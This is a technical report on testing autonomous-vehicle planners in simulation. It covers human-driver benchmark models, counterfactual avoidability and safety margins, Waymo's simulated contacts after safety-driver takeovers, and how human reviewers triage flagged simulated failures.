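1. The simulated driver judges the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead from how large it appears and how quickly it grows. Very slow growth goes unnoticed, as it does for people.
2. The driver imagines many paths that the other vehicle might take, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. Once the vehicle has broken a rule, the driver stops assuming that it will behave.
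3. Surprise builds up while the current plan looks likely to end badly. When it reaches a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan.
4. The driver considers a limited number of plans and chooses between them by weighing collision risk against harsh braking, lost speed and leaving the lane.

In one simulation, a car was following another at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the front car braked. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to decide on an emergency stop and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, for a total reaction time of 1.4 seconds. The driver would have noticed sooner at a shorter distance, so the model produces different reaction times without requiring one to be specified for each type of conflict.

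Schumann and colleagues, who first reported these experiments in a 2025 preprint, tuned the model by hand on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, in which a car turns right at a junction without giving way. The model's median reaction times in that test were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. Like the human drivers, it crashed much more often when the turning car did not stop first. This is good evidence that the model can handle a new situation, although the human data came from only 26 people for each version of the test.

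The model's reaction times vary less than people's because every simulated driver has the same settings. The model leaves out distraction, although about one in ten participants in the harder junction test crashed without any visible reaction. It considers only one other vehicle at a time and assumes that vehicle won't respond. The researchers have tested it only on situations from Britain and North America, plus some African driving data on braking.

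Waymo describes the Reference Driver as "careful and competent", but Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to what people in general do, including their failures. When an oncoming car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle, most participants crashed, and so did the model in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans lowered its crash rate to 51.6%. A planner could therefore match the benchmark in such a conflict and still crash about half the time or more, even though software can evaluate many more plans than a person can. The model is a good guide to what people would do, but whether that is an acceptable standard for a machine is a separate decision.

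A planner that avoids a crash has not always made a better decision. A version of the model that treated the other car's path as certain swerved early and avoided every collision. If the oncoming driver had steered back into the correct lane, the same swerve could have caused one. Developers can check for this by rerunning the conflict with several possible maneuvers by the other vehicle, instead of only the one that happened.

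Unlike NIEON, the Reference Driver does not need an analyst to mark each conflict, so Waymo expects it to suit test sets with thousands of scenarios. Waymo also says the model can anticipate a risk and slow down before a conflict begins, which would overcome NIEON's main limitation. However, the three situations in the published comparison with human data all test the response to another driver's mistake. The research code is available under a non-commercial licence.

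### Could the planner have avoided the crash?

Comparing a planner with human drivers does not show whether the planner itself could have done better. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, test this by rewinding the simulation after a crash by a minimum reaction time and letting the ego vehicle try something else. The other road users also continue under their own driving policies instead of repeating what they did before the crash.

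The researchers first search for other settings of the same planner that would have avoided the crash. If they find some, engineers may be able to fix the defect by adjusting the planner. The researchers also try replacing the planner with a driving policy that has learned from earlier simulations how likely each action is to end in a crash, and that always chooses the least risky one. If only this policy avoids the crash, a better response was possible, but the planner may need a redesign.

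Finding a manoeuvre that avoids the crash proves that the crash was avoidable in the simulator, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it was unavoidable, because a manoeuvre that wasn't tried might have worked.

The result also depends on how far the simulation rewinds. Suppose the ego vehicle hits a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second without braking. One second earlier it was 15 metres away, and could have stopped by braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road. Rewinding by only 0.7 seconds leaves 10.5 metres, and stopping in that distance requires braking at 10.7 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. The same crash then looks unavoidable unless there is room to swerve.

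Nishiyama and colleagues keep the rewind short because going back further could change the whole encounter. But a short rewind can miss a mistake the planner made earlier, such as approaching too fast. To find such mistakes, engineers can repeat the test from several earlier moments and note the last one at which an escape was still possible.

### How close an uneventful drive came to a crash

Most replays end without a collision, but some avoid one only because another driver was paying attention. In *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness*, Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023) measure how badly others would have had to behave for a crash to happen. The team, from ETH Zürich and the reinsurer Swiss Re, designed the measure partly for insurers and regulators.

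The method makes the other road users misbehave a little, then gradually more, until the probability of a collision exceeds a chosen limit ε. The counterfactual safety margin is the smallest amount of misbehaviour, λ, at which this happens:

λ\* = min { λ : P(collision | λ) > ε }

Zanardi and colleagues tried five kinds of misbehaviour: aggressive driving, distraction, ignoring signs or traffic lights, slow reactions, and failing to see the vehicle until it is close. For distraction, λ is the number of seconds a driver looks away.

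In the delivery-van example, a driver who brakes at 6 metres per second squared can avoid a collision by starting to brake within 2.5 seconds. If the gap were 9 metres instead of 18, the limit would be 1 second. Agents that brake immediately avoid a collision in both cases, but the shorter limit shows that the second cut-in is much more dangerous.

An outsider without access to the planner can estimate a range that should contain the true margin. For the lower bound, the simulated vehicle repeats its recorded motion and does nothing to avoid the crash. For the upper bound, it makes the best possible evasive manoeuvre.

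The researchers deliberately impaired a simple planner by delaying its observations by 0.2 seconds or limiting its view to 10 metres. The impaired versions generally had smaller margins, as expected. The margins showed no clear trend between slow and fast traffic, but crashes were more severe at higher speeds, so a developer needs the severity as well as the margin.

Those experiments used simulated traffic, even for the "recorded" drives, so they don't show that a smaller margin predicts more real crashes. Showing that would also require data on how often people misbehave to each degree. Without that data, a developer can compare two planners on the same kind of misbehaviour, but can't say whether a margin of 1 second against distraction is worse than a 30% chance that someone ignores a stop sign.

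### Starting a conflict is not the same as being at fault

The road user labelled the initiator of a conflict is often not the one to blame. For example, a planner that stops for an amber light may surprise a driver behind who expected it to continue. Under Nuro's definition, the planner is the initiator, even if the other driver was following illegally close. Roy-Singh and colleagues state that the label is "not assignment of fault or blame", and Scanlon and colleagues also separate it from responsibility and right of way.

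The scoring of a conflict depends on who is labelled as having started it. If the planner started it, Nuro estimates how likely the other driver was to crash. If the other driver started it, Nuro assesses whether a human would have done better than the planner. A wrong label can therefore make a dangerous manoeuvre by the planner look like a good response to the other driver's mistake.

Replay alone can produce such labels. Roy-Singh and colleagues describe a safety driver who had right of way but took over and let another car go first. In the simulation, the candidate goes ahead, but the replayed car also sets off because the safety driver let it go in the recording. The other car appears to have violated the candidate's right of way and started the conflict, although its real driver did nothing wrong. Nuro rightly considers this a useful test of the candidate's response, but it is not evidence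 that other drivers behave this way.

In several of the real Chandler crashes, Scanlon and colleagues could not tell which driver had run a red light, so they treated Waymo's system as the responder whichever vehicle it replaced. The same crash could therefore supply two responders and no initiator. This rule is workable for testing emergency responses, but it would distort a count of who causes crashes.

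A developer can avoid most of this confusion by recording right of way and traffic violations separately from the initiator label. An engineer can then see that a planner had right of way and still drove badly, for instance by accelerating towards a car that had already entered the junction. Nuro already calculates how well its software obeys the rules and avoids conflicts without assuming that anyone else will react.

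## Simulating past the moment a safety driver took over

The most detailed published use of counterfactual simulation is in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which covers software that was already driving on public roads. The paper lists every contact between Waymo's cars and anything else in part of the Phoenix area, plus the contacts that simulation predicted would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over. The cars covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and another 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

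### Why a takeover hides the outcome

Once a safety driver takes over, the log shows only what the driver did, and nobody can observe what the software would have done. Tesla owners describe this problem in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study. One said of a turn, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." Another took over to avoid a head-on crash at 40 mph but believed the car would have corrected itself.

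Safety drivers step in when a crash looks possible, so the missing outcomes are not a random sample, and a count of real crashes leaves out many of the most dangerous moments. Counting every takeover as a failure would also be wrong, because many are merely cautious and, according to Schwall and colleagues, only a tiny fraction of disengagements happen for safety reasons.

### From takeover to simulated contact

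Waymo's procedure has five steps:

1. The simulator starts the software with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the disengagement. It supplies the recorded sensor data and calculates where the car would have gone.
2. It checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps another road user's recorded position. This stage is plain log replay.
3. If there is an overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the other road user's recorded motion. After a response time, the simulated person brakes, swerves or does both.
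4. The simulator checks again for contact.
5. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the type of object, the impact speed and the angle.

Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with a hypothetical pedestrian on the pavement near a crosswalk. The software begins to slow the car, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind never has to brake. In simulation, the software keeps slowing the car, and the vehicle behind repeats its recorded motion and runs into it. The avoidance model then estimates how the following driver would have responded to a slowing car. Waymo counts a contact only if that response is too late or too weak.

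The simulation covers only a few seconds, which limits pose divergence. The other driver is also easier to model than the traffic agents discussed earlier, because the model only has to reproduce an emergency response.

However, Waymo applies the avoidance model only after the replay has shown an overlap, so the model can only remove contacts, which biases the results toward fewer crashes. The procedure can therefore miss crashes that do not appear in the log replay, such as one with a turning car that cleared the junction in the recording only because the safety driver had stopped for it.

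### The 47 contacts

Waymo's cars were in 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements ended in contact when simulated without the takeover. In two of the 20 real cases, the safety driver had taken over before the contact, and the simulation predicted a somewhat worse impact without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues used the worse outcome for those two and counted them as simulated, so they report 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones.

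The "airbag level" column counts events in which an airbag deployed, or probably would have, in any vehicle involved.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Airbag level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 actual |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 | 1 actual, 4 simulated |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | None |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 1 simulated |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 | None |
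| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stationary car | 1 | 2 | None |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 3 actual, 5 simulated |

In most of the real contacts, someone drove into the back of Waymo's car, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Angled collisions and sideswipes are easier to prevent by taking over, and nearly all of them appear only in simulation. Counting only real crashes would have given one angled collision instead of 15 and three airbag-level events instead of eight, or about one airbag-level event per 2 million miles instead of one per 760,000.

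Waymo sorted the contacts into the four severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). Thirty contacts were S0, 17 were S1, and none were S2 or S3. Even if every simulation was correct, the true rate of S2 and S3 contacts could still be as high as about one per 2 million miles at 95% confidence, given none in 6.1 million miles. Schwall and colleagues say the mileage is too small for meaningful conclusions about these two classes.

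They also report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. For 27 contacts to be under 0.1% of the total, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Contacts per mile are a better measure, because the total includes harmless disengagements and a fleet could improve the percentage by switching off automated driving more often when nothing is wrong.

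### What happened in the simulated crashes

In the most severe of the 47 events, an oncoming driver without right of way turned left across the path of Waymo's car at a junction with traffic lights. The simulated software started braking just before the junction and had slowed the car by 12 mph when the vehicles collided. Schwall and colleagues place this crash near the boundary between S1 and S2. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), S2 begins at a 10% probability of serious injury. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared loses about 1.6 mph every tenth of a second, so a slightly later response might have put this event in S2.

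In another case, a tractor-trailer turned right into the path of Waymo's car without stopping at a stop sign. The software predicted that the truck would enter the lane and braked fully, but the car only slowed from 44 mph to 31 mph before the impact.

Waymo's engineers probably learned more from four less severe crashes. Each time, the car was slowing for a right turn with its indicator on, in a right-hand lane that was splitting in two or had just been formed by two lanes merging. Another driver tried to pass on the right, and the safety driver took over. In simulation, the software made the turn and the vehicles collided. Four such crashes in one year suggest that the software did not allow well enough for drivers passing on the right, even though passing a turning car that way may well be a mistake.

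Schwall and colleagues expect many collisions caused by human error to be "simply unavoidable" while automated vehicles share the road with people. Most of their simulated crashes are poor examples of this. In 27 of the 29, the real car touched nothing after the safety driver took over. The researchers reasonably warn against treating safety drivers as typical motorists, because Waymo picks people with good driving records, trains them and monitors them for drowsiness, and they can focus entirely on watching for trouble. The other driver may also have helped to prevent some of the crashes. Even so, those 27 collisions were still avoidable when the safety driver took over.

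### Assumptions behind the count

The published results use a deterministic model, which gives one fixed response to each situation, so every simulation counts as either a contact or no contact. Suppose that in each of 1,000 takeovers there was a 1% chance that the other driver was too distracted to avoid a crash. The expected number of crashes is ten, but a model of a typical attentive driver would produce none.

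The opposite error happens when the modelled driver crashes but a quicker driver would have avoided the collision. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both errors and suggest probabilistic outcomes, like Nuro's fractions of a collision, as a possible improvement. Takeovers without simulated contact outnumber those with contact by about a thousand to one, so there could easily be more missed crashes than false ones. Waymo said in the same month that it used both deterministic and probabilistic models in its evaluations. Schwall and colleagues chose a deterministic model here for "transparency and simplicity".

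In one event, late at night, a car was coming the wrong way down the lane Waymo's car was using. The researchers judged that its driver was severely impaired or tired and would have kept to the recorded path, so they assumed no response at all. In simulation, the software brakes Waymo's car to a complete stop, and the other car hits it at 29 mph. Assuming equal masses, each car's change in velocity (delta-v) is about 14.5 mph, well above the 10 mph at which Waymo expects front airbags to deploy.

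That is plausible, and it counts against Waymo, because a swerve by the other driver could have prevented the crash. But it means the total depends partly on the researchers' judgement of individual drivers. The wrong-way driver also took the recorded path while a safety driver was controlling Waymo's car, and might have acted differently if the car had stopped in the lane.

For each disengagement, Waymo simulated the software version that was on the car that day. The latest version would probably have had fewer contacts, but engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it. Schwall and colleagues say its results could therefore have been misleading, for the same reason that a planner's score on familiar test segments is misleading. Using the old version was right for a safety estimate, but the figures describe the previous year's software.

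The severity estimates cover only the first impact. The researchers defend this by citing police-reported crashes between vehicles under similar conditions. In 99% of those crashes, and 95% of the fatal ones, no later collision was more severe than the first.

### What outsiders could check

Readers outside Waymo could recalculate the rates, compare the mix of crash types with public statistics and study diagrams of the 11 events that involved airbags, pedestrians or cyclists. But they couldn't rerun the simulations, because the software and the models of human behaviour are proprietary.

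The takeovers that Waymo scored as harmless leave a bigger gap in the evidence. If the method wrongly cleared one in a thousand of 27,000 disengagements, it missed 27 contacts, about as many as it found in simulation. Descriptions of the 47 contacts cannot reveal such errors, but an independent review of a random sample of the cleared cases could have.

Waymo has since described how it checks the simulator it uses for collision-avoidance tests. Before starting driverless service in a new area, it reproduces about 70 simulated scenarios on a test track, using soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. This requirement would reveal whether the simulator exaggerated how well the car brakes. The tests provide good evidence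 about the car's own motion but little about the modelled responses of other drivers.

According to the same paper, Waymo's engineers compare each relevant conflict from simulated takeovers with their library of test scenarios and add new scenarios if the library does not already cover it.

### From simulated contacts to observed crashes

No developer appears to have published a comparable list of simulated contacts since 2020. Nuro's scores for 250,000 replayed miles come closest, but Nuro replayed its logs with a chosen software release instead of simulating only what followed a takeover.

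The truck developer Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports an "Autonomy Performance Indicator" that depends partly on the same kind of judgement. The indicator is meant to show how much of the driving needed no on-site support, such as help from the person in the cab. Aurora still counts miles with such support as successes if it concludes from internal analysis, "including simulation", that the truck did not need it. In that quarter, 79% of loads had a perfect score, or 88% excluding two weeks affected by a software fault. The indicator combines the reclassified miles with the others, so an investor cannot tell how much of the result depends on simulation.

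Waymo now emphasises real crashes involving its driverless cars, where no safety driver can take over and obscure what would have happened. In 2020 it had only 65,000 driverless miles, with one collision, which was far too little for a reliable rate. Its safety dashboard now covers about 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with the 50 predicted by Waymo's benchmark.

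Outsiders can also study real crashes more easily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, describes one such analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, and that their crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available.

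Observed rates are much less informative in a new city. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver covering its Atlanta miles would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while its cars had none. At that rate, an average human driver would also have had none about 30% of the time. Until a new planner has a driverless record, simulating what would have happened without each takeover can reveal dangerous behaviour that safety drivers kept from ending in a crash.

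## Human triage of simulated failures

Automatic checks flag simulated drives that may contain a failure. In triage, people review these drives to separate real defects from simulation artefacts and harmless events, and rank the defects by urgency. According to Topan and colleagues, NVIDIA's framework calculates its reported failure rates from the reviewed results, not from the raw flags.

### Why most flags are false alarms

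Topan and colleagues explain that developers usually tune automatic checks to miss as few failures as possible, because a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm. Recall is the share of real failures that a check flags, and precision is the share of flagged events that are real failures. When failures are rare, a check can have excellent recall but very low precision.

Suppose a developer simulates a million segments, 50 of which contain a real failure. The check has 95% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless segments. On average it catches 47.5 real failures and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so under 5% of the roughly 1,047 flags sent to reviewers are real. At five minutes each, the review takes about 87 hours. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of the real failures they see, they confirm about 43 of the original 50.

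Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of accepting false alarms as real. If they accept 1% of them, they will count ten false alarms along with the 43 real failures. The total of 53 is close to the true 50, but it leaves out seven real failures, and engineers will waste time on ten that do not exist.

A less sensitive check would save work. With 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, reviewers would receive 540 flags and finish in 45 hours, but they would confirm only 36 real failures. Removing faulty recordings before the simulation is a better way to save time because it doesn't make the check miss more failures.

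### Is the data sound?

In *How Quality Metrics Reduced AEB Resimulation Failures from 73% to 3%*, Helmich, Rand and Tamke (2026) describe faulty recordings in tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB). They work for Applied Intuition and are promoting its data platform, so their article is best read as a practice report. In their example, more than 70% of the simulation jobs crashed, although the logs had uploaded without errors.

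They found three causes:

- **Gaps in a signal.** The car's speed and other motion data should arrive 50 times a second. In some logs they were missing for tens of minutes while the cameras and radar recorded normally.
- **Empty segments.** Recorders often run before the sensors start, after they shut down or while the driver takes a break. A common quality check measures the longest gap between messages. A segment with no messages scores zero on that check and passes.
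- **Missing data streams.** The braking test needs the car's position, its motion, the detected objects and the lane lines at the same time. If one is missing, the result is invalid.

Applied Intuition now checks every 30-second segment when the log arrives. A segment passes only if all four streams contain messages and none has a gap longer than one second. The software also keeps the good stretches on either side of a gap instead of rejecting the whole log. In one sample batch, the share of failed jobs fell from 73% to under 3%, and the amount of usable test data from the same drives rose 87-fold, partly because the earlier process had discarded so much. In a larger collection from one car set-up, 74% of the recorded hours were usable.

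Even a one-second gap in the recorded data may be too long for some tests, since a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time. Engineers will notice if the gap crashes the job, but if the simulator fills it with the last known speed, the run may finish and show a collision that looks like the planner's mistake. A reviewer should therefore check the input signals around the flagged moment before judging the driving.

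The developer also needs to record which segments it excludes. If sensors fail most often in heavy rain, removing the faulty segments leaves a test set with too much dry weather.

### Is the event an artefact?

Some artefacts have recognisable signs, such as a replayed car that hits the ego vehicle from behind without braking. Others require a further simulation.

Topan and colleagues describe a "log-to-sim consistency check", which repeats a real drive in simulation with the same vehicle, software version and sensor inputs. Any difference between the two outcomes comes from the simulator. A reviewer can do the same with a flagged segment if an approved planner drove it on the road. If that planner drove the segment safely but also crashes in simulation, the simulator is the likely cause.

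Nuro applies three checks to its reconstructed conflicts. A real crash must also be a crash in the reconstruction, the human model must assign the original outcome some probability, and removing the driver's reaction must not improve the result. Of 82 scenes from the SHRP2 driving study, 81 passed. In the remaining scene, the modelled reaction made the collision worse, and Roy-Singh and colleagues used that scene to improve the model's evasive manoeuvres.

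*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends rerunning failures in a second simulator. *SimFusion* (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a more realistic one to measure how often they disagreed. A failure that appears only in the simple simulator is probably an artefact, and testing in that simulator alone would miss failures that appear only in the realistic one.

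Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence if they share a flaw. Two simulators that replay the other cars' recorded motion will produce the same false rear-end collision, even if their graphics differ. The second simulator should therefore differ in the part the reviewer suspects.

Simulators that generate scenes need extra categories. *WM-Cov* (2026) separates real failures of the driving system from duplicates, invalid scenarios, artefacts and scenes that do not match the conditions the tester requested. For example, it distinguishes a collision caused by another road user who plausibly fails to yield from an emergency stop caused by a broken map connection.

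An artefact can also hide a planner defect, such as the failure to start at a green light in the SimNet experiment. A review form should therefore have separate questions about whether the collision was realistic and whether the planner drove badly before it.

### Who started it, and how severe is it?

If the event is realistic, the reviewer checks which road user the software labelled as the initiator, because the score depends on that label. The reviewer also records who had right of way and whether the planner could reasonably have prevented the conflict even if someone else started it.

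The scoring software usually assigns each simulated failure a severity score, and the reviewer checks the inputs, such as the sizes of the vehicles and when the other driver could have noticed the danger. For example, if the software scored a collision using a car-sized box around a motorcycle, the score needs to be corrected before anyone uses it to set priorities.

### Is it new or a duplicate?

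*Dynasto* (2026) removes nearly identical failures from its test results, then groups the rest into "failure modes" by higher-level features of each drive. It doesn't group them by raw measurements because two cut-ins at slightly different positions across the lane can look unrelated in those. An engineer can then examine a few examples from each group instead of every failure.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that counting failures without considering their similarity can bias an evaluation. This is a particular problem when a search program generates many variants of one scenario, because the program can raise the count by finding the same failure repeatedly.

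When failures come from a random sample of logs, each one counts toward the failure rate, even if several share a cause. If a planner makes the same dangerous cut-in on ten separate drives, the team has only one defect to fix, but removing nine of the failures as duplicates would make the defect look ten times rarer than it is.

### Which component caused it?

A car may brake late because perception detected the obstacle late, the planner misjudged it or the controller responded slowly. Sending the case to the wrong team wastes time. Applied Intuition's *Powering AV Development* (2024), another of the company's practice reports, describes using tags and filters to send each issue to the specialists in perception, localisation or planning.

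Reviewers can often narrow down the cause of a failure by replacing one component's output. If they give the planner a correct list of objects and the failure disappears, the fault is probably in perception. If the failure remains, they can examine the planned path to see whether the planner or the controller is responsible.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help with this work. It used 12 past incidents involving driverless trucks from Volvo Autonomous Solutions, each with a written report and a vehicle recording. For each incident, conventional software extracted a timeline from the recording. Several language-model agents then investigated separately, using different methods, and the system ranked their explanations.

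The system's top three explanations included the correct file in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with eight for a single agent using the same model and tools. With only 12 cases, that difference could be chance. The system's median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Finding the right place in the code was easier than explaining the failure. In three cases the system named a correct file or module, but neither of the two engineers judging the results accepted any of its explanations.

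One incident shows how an early theory can mislead an investigation. A truck that was supposed to stop at the edge of a ramp sometimes drove onto it because briefly exceeding its speed limit switched off the software's search for ground the truck could not cross. The person who reported the problem had seen the excess speed and blamed the speed control. The single agent read this theory and based all three of its explanations on it. In the larger system, an agent that had not seen the theory found the real fault.

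But in another incident, only the agent assigned to examine the reporter's theory found an explanation that both engineers rated fully correct. So it makes sense to keep the theory but have at least one person or agent investigate without it.

### What happens next?

The table gives an example of each verdict and the action that follows.

| Verdict | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | The speed signal stops for three seconds and the simulated car brakes late | The data team repairs or excludes the segment; the run counts as neither a pass nor a failure |
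| Simulation artefact | The candidate drives slightly slower than the expert and a replayed car hits it from behind | Engineers rerun the segment with a reactive driver behind |
| Harmless event | The candidate brakes hard, and correctly, for a child who runs into the road | The planner needs no fix; engineers may adjust the check |
| Conflict started by someone else | A driver runs a red light, and neither the candidate nor a modelled human can avoid the crash | The team keeps the segment as a test of emergency responses |
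| Urgent new defect | The candidate pulls out to pass a van and forces the car behind to brake hard | The planning team fixes it and adds the segment to the regression tests |
| Minor new defect | The candidate waits ten seconds at an empty junction | The planning team schedules a fix |
| Duplicate | The candidate makes the same cut-in around a stopped bus | The reviewer links it to the existing defect and still counts the failure |
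| Unresolved | The cars collide with one traffic model but not with another | A second reviewer examines it; the team reports it separately until someone decides |

Verdicts on individual segments can also lead the developer to make broader changes. In an example from Topan and colleagues, the system performs poorly at junctions between major and minor roads, and the developer can either improve it there or limit its use by asking the driver to take over. If the simulator is too unrealistic, the developer can improve it or choose another. At Nuro, engineers use high-risk conflicts to improve the simulation and the models of human drivers as well as the driving software.

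Verdicts also become training labels, as they did for Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty model. If reviewers repeatedly dismiss a real failure, the model learns that similar scenes are easy, and the developer may test fewer of them. When a verdict is corrected, the developer therefore has to update the training data and release figures as well as the defect list. This is practical only if the team stores each verdict with its reason and the planner and simulator versions.

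### Sorting flags automatically

Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could rank flagged failures so that reviewers see the most worrying ones first. In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1, on real dashcam videos from Nexar. It found almost none of the collisions before they trained it for the task. Training raised its overall accuracy from 35.35% to 77.27% and its F1 score for collisions from 0.00 to 0.69.

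The F1 score combines precision and recall. If the two are equal, an F1 of 0.69 means the model finds 69% of collisions and 69% of its collision labels are correct. If a developer used a model with that recall to discard flags in the earlier example, only 33 of the 47.5 real failures would reach the reviewers, who would confirm about 30 instead of 43. Using the model to order the flags avoids this loss if the reviewers check all of them.

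A simulator already calculates whether two vehicles touched. Reviewers have the harder task of deciding whether the contact was realistic and whether the planner caused it, and a model's accuracy on the test's real videos cannot show how well it does that. Before relying on a model for triage, the developer needs to test it on past simulations with carefully checked verdicts.

### How often reviewers agree

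No developer appears to have published how often its reviewers agree about simulated failures. The closest evidence comes from real near-crashes. In *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024), three trained raters at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute independently graded events from SHRP2 on a four-level scale, from critical to lower severity.

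| Guidance | Events | All three raters agreed | At least two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief labels only | 76 | 22% | 75% |
| First full set of rules | 32 | 9% | 66% |
| Revised rules with worked examples | 32 | 25% | 94% |
| Same revised rules, larger set | 100 | 32% | 85% |

The rules set thresholds for approach speed and time to collision. For example, a near-crash counts as critical only if the approach speed is at least 30 mph and one further condition is met, such as a time to collision of half a second or less. Agreement among the raters fell at first, while they were learning to estimate these values, and improved after they received clearer instructions and 17 worked examples.

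The final figure of 85% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because three people choosing among four levels at random would produce at least one matching pair 62.5% of the time. All three would agree about 6% of the time, so the raters did much better than chance. Still, in 23% of the final events, their highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart.

In one early example, a car turned left across a driver's path on a wet road, and the three raters rated the event critical, moderate and low. The rater who chose "low" noted that the driver had reacted correctly, while the one who chose "critical" cited the rapid manoeuvre and the weather. In the final test, the raters disagreed most about events involving pedestrians and cyclists, where their highest and lowest ratings were 1.5 levels apart on average, compared with 0.7 for rear-end conflicts.

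Reviewers of simulations should agree about severity more often than raters who had to estimate speeds and distances from video and incomplete sensor data, because the simulator records both. However, it does not measure whether another driver's behaviour was realistic.

In an older experiment, reported in *The traffic conflict technique*, observers rated the severity of filmed conflicts three times. Correlations between observers, and between one observer's repeated ratings, ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, which seems much better than the previous result. But correlation mainly measures whether people put events in a similar order, so it can be high even if one person always gives stricter ratings than another.

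The observers' ratings also correlated only moderately (0.43 to 0.66) with an objective measure of severity. Some of the mismatch may come from dangers the objective measure left out. Even when reviewers agree with one another, a team still needs to check their verdicts against other evidence.

Much of the disagreement in the Volvo study arose because one engineer was stricter than the other. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases and the other in four, although both had seen the actual fix. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other rejected. This kind of disagreement makes a planner's results depend on who reviews them. A written standard with borderline examples could reduce it.

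### Reviewer errors and safeguards

Labelling a simulated failure an "artefact" is convenient because it ends the review without creating work for the planning team. A developer can make the label harder to misuse by requiring the reviewer to name the cause and rerun the segment with that cause removed. If the reviewer blames a replayed car that failed to brake, the collision should disappear when a realistic simulated driver controls that car. Counting artefacts by cause also shows which simulator repairs would save the most review time.

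Blind double review, in which a second person judges each case without seeing the first verdict, can recover many wrongly dismissed failures. In the earlier example, reviewers dismiss about five real failures along with 1,000 false alarms. If a second reviewer also misses one real failure in ten, independently of the first, 47 of the original 50 remain instead of 43. Reviewing all the dismissed cases again takes another 84 hours. The gain will be smaller in practice, because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things.

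McClafferty and Walker recommend that a senior rater review every completed annotation and that a manager settle disagreements if necessary. They suggest extra checks for events involving pedestrians or cyclists. However, the senior rater reviews finished work, so the first rating may influence the second.

Auditing a random sample of dismissed cases takes less time but can easily miss real failures. If the 1,005 dismissed cases include five real failures, an audit of 200 has about a one-in-three chance of finding none of them. Auditors can improve their chances by also checking the cases with the highest estimated severity.

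A more direct way to measure reviewers' accuracy is to mix known failures into the cases they review without identifying them. If reviewers dismiss five out of 50, their estimated error rate on these failures is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. The planted failures must be as subtle as ordinary ones, because obvious crashes are easier to catch and would make the estimated error rate too low.

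The team can also use planted failures to check for fatigue by comparing results from the beginning and end of a shift. McClafferty and Walker found that agreement between at least two raters fell from 94% in the smaller set to 85% in the larger one, and they suggest fatigue, the wider variety of events and the longer period of work as possible reasons. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because the smaller set had only 32 events and agreement among all three raters rose. Short sessions and a random order of cases are still sensible, since they prevent tired reviewers from always seeing the same kind of event.

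Reviewers face more pressure to dismiss failures before a release, when one confirmed failure may delay months of work. The team should set the rules for each verdict before it sees the candidate's results, and the reviewers should not report to the manager responsible for the release date. If reviewers suddenly attribute more failures to simulator artefacts in the last week before release, the team should audit those verdicts unless a change to the simulator explains the rise.

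Hindsight can make reviewers too harsh or too lenient. They may think a planner that crashed should have recognised a danger that was not yet visible, or excuse a reckless manoeuvre that ended safely because another driver made room. To reduce both errors, the review tool can pause the replay before the outcome and show the rest only after reviewers have said what the planner should do next. It can also hide whether the candidate or an approved planner was driving.

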